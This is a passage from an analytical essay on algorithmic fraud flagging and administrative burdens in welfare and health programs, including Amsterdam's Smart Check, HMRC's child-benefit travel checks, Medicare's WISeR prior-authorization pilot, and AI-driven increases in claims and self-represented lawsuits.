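Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so the model was harder on Dutch people by that measure, but it was harder on everyone else by the other three. Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

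A model usually cannot satisfy all of these measures at once. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 20% of the first group's are faulty, compared with 10% of the second's. In both groups, a model catches 80% of the faulty applications and flags 5% of the sound ones. In the first group, it flags 160 people correctly and 40 wrongly, so 20% of its flags are wrong. In the second, it flags 80 correctly and 45 wrongly, so 36% are wrong. Someone with a sound application has the same chance of being flagged in either group, but a flag is less reliable in the second. Making flags equally reliable while still catching 80% of the faulty applications in both groups would give people with sound applications different chances of being flagged.

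When Amsterdam tried the model on real applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. The city then changed the training data to give more weight to Western applicants whose cases had needed investigating and non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. The difference between the two groups nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct, got wider.

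From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem barely rose. Part of the reason was that the threshold was too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data had needed investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a score that looked high in training was common in practice. Lighthouse Reports concluded that a higher threshold would have solved that problem, but that the new bias would have been harder to fix.

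The city shelved Smart Check in November 2023. The project's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable than Lighthouse Reports'. It describes positive pilot results on the chosen measures and says the project ended because the city council shared the concerns of a council representing welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports' account is more persuasive because it is based on counts of right and wrong flags that the city supplied. Either way, the city found the faults in a three-month trial.

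DWP ran into the same conflict between measures when it assessed its Universal Credit model for 2024–25. The model referred requests from foreign nationals more often, but caseworkers rejected about the same share of referred requests whatever the nationality. Referrals were therefore about equally accurate for all nationalities, yet a larger share of foreign claimants had to prove an honest request. Older claimants did worse on both measures, because the model referred them more often and a smaller share of those referrals were correct. DWP could test only age among the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. It plans to retrain the model and continues to use it in the meantime.

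### Child benefit and the missing return flights

In August 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), started stopping child benefit for families who appeared to have emigrated. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, and some keep receiving it after moving abroad. HMRC may have no contact with a family between the first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday. It had the Home Office, the interior ministry, compare claims with airline passenger data and report anyone who seemed to have left for more than 12 weeks. The data mostly record who intended to travel, so a missed flight can look like a departure.

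The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the scheme's 2024 pilot, in which experienced staff looked up each match in HMRC's payroll records and dropped 12% of the matches because the person was evidently still working in Britain. HMRC then investigated 3,656 families and judged 61% of them ineligible. That was a higher rate than in its other child benefit checks, which found fraud or error in about half of cases.

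For the full launch, HMRC planned to use the same kind of staff as in the pilot, but they were not available in time. It hired temporary workers instead, decided the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. It stopped each family's payments and then asked for proof of residence. People who had travelled to most of Europe got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, up from six pages in the pilot. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, and HMRC only noticed this after the launch.

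Simon Pilbrow flew with his family from Heathrow to Vienna and back for a five-day trip in 2023. Two years later HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his child benefit, The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reported. The data showed another parent on a flight that she had never checked in for because she was in hospital with sepsis. Northern Irish families who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin seemed never to have returned. Parents had to prove that they had not emigrated, even though HMRC's own payroll records contained evidence that many of them were working in Britain.

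By October HMRC had opened 23,794 cases. The auditors estimate that 38% ended with the family found ineligible, while 59% ended with the family confirmed as eligible or were dropped because of the payroll check. On the same basis, the pilot had found 54% ineligible. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported that about 13,700 families had wrongly lost payments. The true number may be higher. Under the pilot's rules, HMRC ended the payments of people who didn't reply, so some of the "ineligible" families may only have missed a letter, like the people who lose Medicaid for procedural reasons.

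HMRC had a serious argument for the scheme, which it expected to place only a small burden on wrongly flagged families. The scheme left about 290 families alone for each one it contacted, while the alternative was to ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility from time to time. The argument would have been strong if flagged families had only had to fill in a form, but they lost their income first.

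Stopping payments before families replied also saved very little. At 2026–27 rates, child benefit for two children is about £195 a month. If all of the roughly 9,600 ineligible families had two children, paying them for an extra month while they answered would have cost about £1.9 million, compared with the £60 million HMRC estimates it saved. HMRC now gives families a month to reply before it stops payments. It has restored the payroll check at the start, and it relaunched the scheme in March 2026 at 50 new cases a week.

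The £60 million saving shows the incentive to use such flags. HMRC saved about £2,500 for each case it opened, so by the break-even rule the launch was a financial success even though most of its flags were wrong. HMRC later faced more than 22,500 phone calls, hearings in Parliament and a loss of public trust.

### Asking the banks

Britain's next check covers far more people. A 2025 law lets DWP order banks to search for accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance and show certain signs of ineligibility. Sullivan's guide for welfare advisers, *Benefits and banks*, lists likely signs, including savings above £16,000, the limit for Universal Credit, and several weeks of spending abroad. DWP doesn't need to suspect anyone in particular before it asks, and banks aren't allowed to share transaction details. The government confirmed in a written answer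 on November 2, 2026 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026) that it had sent the first notice. It declined to name the bank and said it expects the checks to eventually cover nearly everyone on the three benefits.

The bank search uses a fixed rule, and officials have said that AI will play no part in decisions about claimants. Its flags can still easily be wrong. An account may hold money in trust for a relative, savings that the benefit rules ignore, or the current month's wages, which don't count as savings. DWP must consider what it already knows about a claimant before it suspends payments, but Sullivan points out that the law doesn't require it to ask the claimant first. Claimants can appeal a decision that they are not entitled to the benefit, but not a suspension. DWP also doesn't plan to tell people every time a bank reports them.

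The government expects the search to find between 50,000 and 100,000 overpayments a year, according to GB News' *DWP to 'force banks to trawl through YOUR account'*. If wrong flags outnumbered right ones by the same ratio as in the child benefit launch, about 78,000 to 155,000 people a year would come under suspicion over money they were entitled to. DWP could clear many of them using its own files, without contacting them, and the burden will depend largely on whether it does.

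### After the agency clears someone

People can face delays and more paperwork even when an agency eventually clears them. HMRC had closed 76% of the cases of eligible families by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December, so some families were still waiting in the new year. It could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restart payments. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC presented this as a sign that the harm was limited, but people had to claim compensation and show financial loss or distress to get it.

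In Michigan, much of the harm came from the wait itself. The agency opened 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022, as claims surged during the pandemic. At the end of that period, about 800,000 cases were still open, and the agency had made no payments on nearly 80% of them, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported. Many of those claims were presumably fraudulent, but the honest claimants among them went unpaid too. Carr wrote in 2024 that people MiDAS had wrongly accused years earlier were still failing credit checks.

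Amsterdam's investigators can ask for bank statements, call people in for meetings and visit their homes. Lighthouse Reports found in several countries that such investigations can be traumatic even when they find no wrongdoing.

Someone who has been through this may decide never to claim again, though this is hard to measure because an agency keeps no file on people who don't apply. If one in twenty of the 49,500 honest people in the example gave up their benefit for good, the agency's accounts would show a saving, but the program would lose 2,475 eligible recipients, almost one for every three fraud cases it caught.

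### When scoring is worth it

Fraud against benefit programs is real and sometimes large. DWP overpaid £9.9 billion in 2025–26, or 3.2% of its benefit spending, though that figure includes honest mistakes. In 2020, auditors reported 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests for Universal Credit advances, worth at least £98 million, in the first year and a half of online applications. By the end of 2023, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had charged 162 people with fraud and recovered more than $90 million, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023). Catching an overpayment early also helps a claimant who made an honest mistake, because the debt stays small.

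An agency that gives up risk scores still has to check some recipients. In the example, it would have to investigate 800,000 people at random to find 8,000 fraud cases, and 792,000 of those people would be honest. The model finds the same number of cases while flagging 49,500 honest people. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reports that before DWP had its model, everyone who wanted an advance had to attend a face-to-face meeting. DWP now pays about 1.4 million advances a year, and for most of those claimants a score they never see is much less trouble than a trip to an office. Some Dutch councils also had encouraging results. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that half of the first 100 people their software flagged turned out to be cheating, although that is a small test and the report doesn't show what caseworkers would have found without the software.

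Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that critics rely too much on MiDAS, and that automation cures error and bias as well as causing them. This is fair, but more typical systems don't clearly vindicate scoring either. DWP found that its model was about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud. But DWP puts fraud and error in advances at no more than £60 million of the £800 million it pays out, and if the share of fraudulent requests is similar, more than three-quarters of the model's flags could be wrong. Over three years the model led caseworkers to reject about 7,000 requests and directly saved less than £5 million. DWP has not said what the model cost.

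A much larger DWP program, Targeted Case Review, uses simple rules to choose existing claims for a full review. Claimants get two weeks to send evidence and then have a telephone interview. In 2024–25 the program found errors in 20% of the claims it reviewed, compared with 24% in the random sample. DWP says the two figures aren't fully comparable because the reviews look for larger errors, which is a good reason not to conclude that the rules do worse than random selection. From 2022 to 2025 the reviews saved about £581 million and cost £358 million. They also put roughly 910,000 people with correct claims through a review.

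Scoring can therefore reduce the burden on honest people if it replaces a wider check. It adds to the burden if the agency keeps its existing checks as well, or investigates more people because flagging them costs less. Amsterdam intended its model to reduce investigations, but investigations increased. An agency can find out which has happened by keeping a random comparison group and counting the total number of people it contacts before and after it introduces scoring.

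The agency also needs to check its own files before it contacts anyone. If staff in the example compared each flagged case with wage records, and this cleared 80% of the honest people and, by mistake, 5% of the fraudulent ones, 9,900 honest people and 7,600 fraudulent ones would remain. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 14% to 43%. HMRC's payroll check was a step of this kind, and the launch went badly partly because HMRC postponed it. Language models could also help most with this kind of check, since the difficulty for HMRC's temporary staff was judging what the payroll records meant.

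Even then, more than half of the flagged people in the example would be honest, so the agency should keep paying everyone it flags while it asks questions, and should have evidence before it demands money back. It will lose some money to real fraud this way. The losses could be high with advances, because a thief who gets the money will probably disappear with it. DWP's pause on advances, which delayed the typical payment by a day, is therefore much easier to defend than stopping a monthly benefit that a family has received for ten years.

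Agencies often resist publishing details of their models because fraudsters could use them. DWP withheld 17 fields from the official public record of its advances model for this reason, and has not published the signs that banks will look for. This is a reasonable case for keeping a threshold or a list of signs secret, but not for withholding the number of honest people a check has flagged, which would not help anyone plan a fraud.

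## Denial and delay in health insurance

When Britain's tax authority wrongly flagged a family, it had to stop a payment, and the family noticed. A health insurer that requires prior authorization hasn't paid yet, so it saves money for as long as the patient waits for an answer, even if it eventually approves the request.

Private insurers seldom publish the instructions they give their reviewers, but Medicare has published detailed ones for a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. Traditional Medicare had rarely required advance approval, but in these states it now asks for approval for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A private company in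 each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays the company a share of what its refusals save.

### From the doctor's office to payment

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes how a doctor in Texas requests approval to give a Medicare patient a steroid injection for back pain. The doctor's office collects the patient's records and sends a request by fax, mail or website, either to Cohere Health, which reviews requests for Texas, or to the region's Medicare claims contractor, which forwards it to Cohere. Cohere first checks that the treatment is on the program's list, that the doctor practices in Texas and that the patient's Medicare number is valid. If a detail is missing, Cohere dismisses the request without considering whether the patient needs the injection, and the office has to start again.

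Cohere then compares the records with Medicare's coverage rules for the treatment. Language models could help most at this step, since the evidence is often buried in a doctor's notes. CMS expects the companies to use "enhanced technology" alongside clinicians, but outsiders know little about the systems the companies chose. An anonymous engineer at one of the companies told the online magazine Think Global Health that the AI works much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades.

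If the records meet the rules, the company can approve the request immediately. Humata Health, which reviews requests for Oklahoma, told the magazine that it approves 88% of them immediately and that a physician and a nurse look at the rest. Software can recommend a refusal, but CMS requires a clinician to review the request and confirm that it fails the coverage rules before the company issues one. The engineer's statement that CMS employees make the final decisions conflicts with CMS's rules and Humata's account.

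The clinician's review is a useful safeguard, partly because it makes refusing a request more work than approving it. But the clinician may not judge the request independently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who are supposed to check them. CMS's guide gives the companies three days to answer a routine request and two for an urgent one, but sets no minimum time for the clinician's review.

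The company then sends a refusal letter, which software could easily draft. The letter has to explain the decision in detail and tell the doctor's office that it can resubmit as often as it likes. On a resubmission, the doctor can ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition. The company must also suggest suitable alternatives to the treatment it refused.

An approval lasts 120 days, but the doctor's office still needs a tracking number to put on the bill. The regional contractor's computers generate these numbers in batches, a process that doesn't require AI and can take 24 to 36 hours. In Arizona, doctors who had approval were refused payment because the number often arrived days later, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

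A doctor can also skip the request, treat the patient and send the bill. The contractor then suspends payment while the company asks for the medical records. If the records don't arrive within 45 days, the contractor denies the claim on procedural grounds, as happens in Medicaid. Traditional Medicare used to review less than 1% of claims manually, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office.

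A doctor whose request is turned down can resubmit it, but Medicare's formal appeals process covers only denied claims. To appeal, the doctor has to give the treatment anyway, bill for it and wait for the contractor to deny the claim. Few clinics will want to implant an expensive device at the risk of not being paid. A small number of successful appeals would therefore be weak evidence that few refusals were wrong.

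### Why a wrong refusal can pay

According to an essay by Stanford scholars cited by Think Global Health, most appeals against refusals made by algorithms succeed, but the process intimidates many patients. A high reversal rate is a bad sign, but the error rate for all refusals may be lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A high reversal rate also doesn't mean that the insurer lost money by refusing.

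Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 treatments that cost $2,000 each. Ten patients appeal and win, and each appeal costs the insurer $100 to handle. The insurer spends $21,000 on those ten patients and keeps the $180,000 it owed for the other 90. Its reversal rate on appeal is 100%, yet it is $179,000 better off than if it had approved every request. With these numbers, the insurer would lose money by refusing only if more than 95% of the patients appealed and won.

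The insurer saves money by refusing claims because when it loses an appeal, it pays little more than it already owed. This calculation leaves out the costs it faces if members leave, regulators intervene, or doctors stop accepting its patients, but those costs depend little on whether any one refusal was right.

People sometimes explain delay by the interest an insurer earns while it holds on to the money, but the interest on one patient's claim is tiny. At 5% a year, $2,000 earns about $13 in seven weeks. The total becomes substantial across millions of claims, but insurers save more on treatment they never have to pay for, because patients recover, accept something cheaper, pay for it themselves, change insurers or die.

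Some of these patients lose nothing. Someone whose back stops hurting during the wait has little use for a steroid injection. This is the argument for ordeals, but it works only if the people who would gain most are also the most likely to persist. In prior authorization, the doctor's office does most of the persisting. Whether a refused request is eventually approved depends heavily on how many staff the clinic has, which has little to do with how much the patient needs treatment. Hospitals in Washington say that the website of Virtix Health, the reviewing company, shows a request's progress only to the employee who sent it, so nobody else can follow up if that employee is on vacation.

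In February 2026, a neurosurgeon recommended a spinal injection for Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington who was in too much pain to drive or leave the house. Virtix refused the request on March 4. Edgerly canceled an anniversary cruise and tried to pay for the injection himself, but the clinic wouldn't take the money while it was contesting the refusal. Virtix approved the request on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first application, and after the injection Edgerly could walk again. This account comes from *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the Medicare pilot. The report doesn't explain why Virtix refused.

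### What the companies earn

Medicare normally pays its contractors for the cost of their reviews, but in WISeR it pays the companies according to the spending they prevent. Under CMS's guide, the payment for a refusal is B × (1 − D) × 25% × Q. B is the average amount Medicare recently paid in the state for the treatment and anything else billed with it on the same day. D is the share of claims for that treatment that the old contractors already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that the companies don't earn money from savings Medicare was already making. Q is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on a quality score.

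EFF and other critics say the companies receive up to 20% of the savings. The guide's 25% is the rate before the deductions, and CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, which may explain the difference.

For a treatment where B is $2,000 and D is 10%, the company earns $450 for refusing it and nothing for approving it. CMS withholds the $450 if the company approves a resubmission sent within 120 days, and takes it back if the doctor later wins an appeal. It also pays only once per patient and treatment, however many times the office submits the request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this encourages accurate decisions at the first review, because the company bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission.

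That is true if the doctor's office comes back. Suppose a clinician's review costs the company $50, and the office resubmits a wrongly refused request and wins with probability q. Refusing then earns the company $450 × (1 − q) on average, but costs $50 for the first review and another $50 × q for the second. The net gain is $400 − $500q, so the company comes out ahead unless at least 80% of offices come back and win. The $50 is a guess, but at $100 a review the threshold is still about 64%.

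The quality score barely changes this. With the lowest score, the payment falls to $405, and the break-even share of offices that come back falls only from 80% to 78%. The company also loses 10% on all its other refusals in that quarter, which could be a large sum, but it could make up the loss with 11% more refusals of the kind that earn a payment.

CMS audits decisions and can impose stronger penalties by withholding all payments or removing a company from the pilot. A company that hopes to be paid until 2031 has good reason to avoid these penalties. Neither EFF nor the reporters who have covered the released records describe a document showing that a company refused a request in order to earn the fee. The payment scheme gives the companies a motive, but that is far from proof that they acted on it.

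Private insurers have a larger motive to refuse care. Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps most of what a refusal saves, rather than a quarter. However, unhappy members can switch plans, while a patient in Washington who dislikes Virtix can't change reviewers without leaving traditional Medicare.

The formula also overstates what a refusal saves, because it doesn't subtract the cost of the treatment a patient has instead, even though the companies have to suggest alternatives. In the study of Medicare's drug plans, about half the patients whom prior authorization deterred took another drug of the same type. If something similar happens with injections and implants, Medicare will pay for the substitute and also pay the company a quarter of the overstated saving.

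Since July 2026, companies have had to exempt doctors from the checks if they have made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. An exemption lasts at least a year, during which the company can ask for records on no more than ten claims. This is a sensible way to reduce the burden, because it ends checks that have found little. But a second refusal disqualifies a doctor who has made only ten requests, and the company that issues the refusals earns nothing from a doctor it has exempted.

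### The first months

EFF sued CMS under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2026, after the agency failed to release records about the pilot. CMS has since handed over contracts, status reports and complaints. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 more in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*).

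CMS's own letters are the best evidence of the pilot's problems, which the agency had no reason to exaggerate. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes warnings to four of the six companies between January and March. On February 6, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. On February 27, it wrote to Zyter, in Arizona, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. In March, it told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters and about patterns of refusals that raised questions. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. The released records contain no written reply from Virtix.

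The Ohio company, Innovaccer, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software would be late. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. But its website, due to open on January 5, also missed an extended deadline of February 5, and Ohio doctors complained in March of waiting weeks for answers. One wrote that requests had gone more than a month and a half without a tracking number, so patients had to cancel surgery. These comments can't show how common the delays were, since people with complaints are the most likely to fill in a feedback form, but they do show that automatic approval didn't protect patients when the approvals couldn't reach doctors.

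Most of these delays came from unfinished websites and missing paperwork, and few from a model's judgment. CMS announced the pilot only six months before it began and kept to the date despite the warnings. The records suggest that officials risked delay because they were in a hurry, not because they wanted delay for its own sake. The delays that continued after the letters went out are harder to excuse.

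In April, approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals were taking 15 to 20 days for both urgent and routine requests, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. Cantwell's office compared these waits with earlier ones of one day for urgent requests and three days for routine ones. That comparison is doubtful, because the earlier figures match the deadlines the office attributes to CMS and most of these treatments hadn't needed approval before. Even so, the April waits were far longer than CMS's three-day limit for routine requests.

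A Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals found that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks. The association represents hospitals that dislike the pilot and earn money from the procedures. But its members also reported hiring staff to handle the paperwork, which they would be unlikely to do just to support a complaint.

Some of the burden falls on patients even when they are approved. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February he learned after arriving that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later. The two trips took ten hours. The clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form about how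 he felt, and he hasn't gone.

### How many requests they refused

According to EFF, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and Virtix and one other company together refused over 20,000. Not all of these patients went without treatment. A company can refuse a request because of a technical error or a missing document, and the doctor can send it again the same day. But a refusal within three days also counts as a decision made on time. The Senate Finance Committee's *Resolution to Provide for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (2026), a background note arguing for repeal, says that companies often meet the deadline by refusing, which forces the doctor's office to start again.

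In Texas, 62% of requests were approved on the first submission, and 84% after physicians at Cohere had reviewed them, PYMNTS reported. The physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that weren't approved at first, or 58%. If the first figure shows what software approved alone, this is the strongest argument for clinician review, because software that is good at recognizing clear approvals can still be a poor guide to which requests to deny. Treating every unapproved request as a refusal would have turned away 22 patients in every hundred, although Cohere's own physicians thought Medicare should cover them.

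Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024, so the final refusal rate in Texas was about twice theirs. This comparison, which critics often make, is weak because CMS chose the treatments in WISeR on the suspicion that doctors overused them, so more refusals would be expected. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center that runs the pilot, said officials had expected some difference from Medicare Advantage at the start. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what to send.

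Humata said it approved 88% of Oklahoma's requests immediately, while Virtix refused most of Washington's, although the coverage rules are mostly similar. The companies may count requests differently, or doctors in one state may send better records. But if a patient's chance of approval depends on which company reviews the request, some of the companies are misapplying the rules. CMS could test this by sending the same sample of requests to all six companies.

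### The case for the pilot

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) starts its case with waste, citing an estimate that 25% of American health spending could be cut without harming anyone's health. That estimate includes many kinds of waste that reviewing knee operations can't reduce. The agency that advises Congress on Medicare estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Even the higher figure is only about 0.6% of the $1.03 trillion that all of Medicare spent the following year. It is still a lot of money, and unnecessary treatment can hurt people. One study estimated that care from providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths among Medicare patients.

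Medicare has also used advance approval. Spending on regular non-emergency ambulance rides fell when Medicare began requiring approval for them, and an evaluation found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, even though some patients had been refused rides. Medicare also began requiring approval for five outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections. Its spending on them fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. This comparison has no control group and spans the pandemic, so the requirement may not have caused the whole fall. The ambulance evaluation is good evidence that a check on a well-chosen service can save money without measurable harm.

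But in those programs, Medicare's ordinary contractors did the reviews and received no share of the savings. The programs show that prior authorization can work in traditional Medicare, but they do not show what happens when the reviewer earns more by refusing. CMS could have tested the AI and the payment scheme separately by paying some of the six companies a flat fee per review. Because it changed both at once, any rise in refusals will be hard to attribute to either.

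A lower price may have been a simpler answer to one of the worst problems, the overuse of skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that won't heal. These products were among CMS's main examples of abuse. On the day WISeR began, CMS separately introduced a flat price of $127.14 per square centimeter for them, which it expected to cut spending by 90% and save nearly $20 billion a year, according to Think Global Health. A lower price removes the reason to overuse a product without requiring patients to prove anything. Skin substitutes made up less than 1% of the requests in Washington, the Senate Finance Committee's note reports, and most patients facing delays wanted treatment for chronic pain or incontinence.

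Some doctors have come to like parts of the system. The Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* quotes its president, Jayesh Shah, calling updates to Cohere's website an encouraging sign for doctors who had been reluctant to use it. According to Cohere, most approved requests in Texas get an answer the same day. Doctors are better off knowing before they operate that Medicare will pay, since under the old system of reviewing bills they sometimes found out afterward that it wouldn't.

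### Congress and the next treatments

GAO decided on May 12, 2026, that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before it took effect. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO concluded that it was a rule because it placed new requirements on doctors and could affect whether their claims were paid. The decision opened the way for a vote to cancel the pilot. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) records that on July 16 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the measure, and that every Republican who voted was opposed.

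Mike Crapo, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, defended the pilot as a test on a few non-emergency services with a history of overuse. He said that "board-certified clinicians" make the final decision when problems arise (Wilkerson 2026, *GOP blocks effort to end Medicare test of AI prior authorization*). CMS promises only a clinician with an appropriate license. The American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older Americans, oppose the pilot.

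The parties agree more about prior authorization in general than the vote suggests. The day before, Republicans and Democrats on a House committee had passed a bill to limit the practice in Medicare Advantage and make insurers report their refusal rates. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would bar federal spending on WISeR. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left the pilot running. The law expires on December 11, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, so the pilot could lose its funding in the next spending bill or a later one.

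If the program survives, CMS may expand it. A June 2025 planning document lists services that the agency might add in later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Waiting 20 days for a spinal injection means 20 more days of pain. Some cancers would progress during a wait that long, and a patient who needs an air ambulance has no time to resubmit a request.

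## When claimants use AI too

A doctor's office can resubmit a refused request to Medicare's WISeR pilot as often as it likes, and a language model can write each new version in seconds. Patients, benefit claimants and people taking a welfare office to court can use the same tools. Burdens that relied on the effort of writing now deter fewer people. This helps many eligible claimants, but institutions also receive more paperwork than they planned for, and some institutions are looking for burdens that software can't handle for claimants.

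### What the software takes over

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes how AI can reduce each of the three costs. AI can reduce learning costs by explaining rules in plain language, comparing them with a person's circumstances and pointing out benefits the person had never heard of. It can reduce compliance costs by writing the letter, attaching the documents and keeping track of deadlines. It can also follow up on stalled cases, which spares the claimant some of the psychological cost of explaining everything again to each new official.

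These savings undermine the ordeal. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, an ordeal with a burden of 11 units deterred the person who would gain 10 from the benefit but not the one who would gain 100. Suppose the ordeal is a long form and software does nine-tenths of the work. The burden on each of them falls to about 1 unit, so both apply. If the agency made the form ten times longer, the burden would return to 11 units for a person with the software but rise to 110 for anyone filling it in by hand. If the person who would gain 100 had to fill it in by hand, the longer form would wrongly deter them.

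A form that no longer works as an ordeal can still collect information if the answers are true. Schmitz and colleagues include a Brazilian case in which people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. An agency that can no longer judge a document by its appearance has to check with the issuer.

More claims also cost more money. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so if AI brought take-up close to 100%, the government would have to find more money or pay each person less. A legislature that wants every eligible person to claim should welcome the extra claims, but one that relied on a burdensome form to keep spending down would have to cut spending openly.

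How much relief claimants get is less certain. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people whose applications for SNAP had failed at least once. Participants read a simulated rejection letter and questioned an assistant that the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and a state's policy manual. Some expected to speak more freely to software than to a caseworker, because they would feel less watched. But Jo and colleagues found that the assistant also created new burdens, because people had to work out how far to trust it, and that some of the relief might come from trusting it too much. Recipients who break SNAP's reporting rules can lose the benefit or face fraud charges, so a confident wrong answer can do serious harm. Nine of the ten participants had a degree, and none was using the assistant for a real application, so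 the study is better evidence of what such people expect than of what happens to a typical applicant.

### Is there a surge?

Schmitz and colleagues define agentic flooding as an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that substantially strains the service. To look for examples, they had a language model with web search suggest services in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and courts. They kept a service from the resulting list of 2,288 only if AI could plausibly make requests to it easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to the public's use of AI. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, and officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them.

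The dataset can't show that AI caused the surges, because it includes only services where someone had already attributed a surge to AI, with no unaffected services for comparison. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The researchers make no causal claim. The cases are more useful as a description of what officials are noticing. In 87% of them, people used AI to generate text and mostly handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests had become more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Other uses of AI may be harder to spot, since a web form completed by software looks like any other.

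The best measurements of the surge come from US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer rose from about 11% in 2005–2022 to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases reached 41,490 that year, up from an earlier annual average of 23,210. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs, mainly in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear complaint. Patent and securities cases barely changed.

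Shah and Levy also ran AI-detection software on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise in cases, because everyone got access to it at once, which left no comparison group.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the rise. Household debt was growing, and federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf had cut back, so more people may have had to sue for themselves. The paper also argues that AI detectors are unreliable. The single false alarm among the 800 older complaints largely answers that objection, although the sample included complaints written by lawyers and so can't show how many people without lawyers used AI. The economic explanation is harder to rule out. A second study,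 *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise in about 2.8 million filings that persisted after the researchers adjusted for earlier trends and other factors. AI probably explains part of the rise, but nobody can yet say how much.

The new cases don't look much weaker than the old ones. Among cases without a lawyer that ended within six months, judges dismissed about 63%, up from 60%, while settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23% and outright wins stayed below 1%. Cases took no longer to finish, but they created more work. By mid-2025, there were 38% more docket entries (the court's record of motions, responses and orders) per case in the first six months. Docket entries also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, so people without lawyers are not the only source of the increase.

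Shah and Levy are inconsistent about benefits. They put disability benefits appeals among the cases where self-representation barely rose, but later list benefits appeals among the largest increases. The evidence from Germany is more direct.

### Germany's social courts

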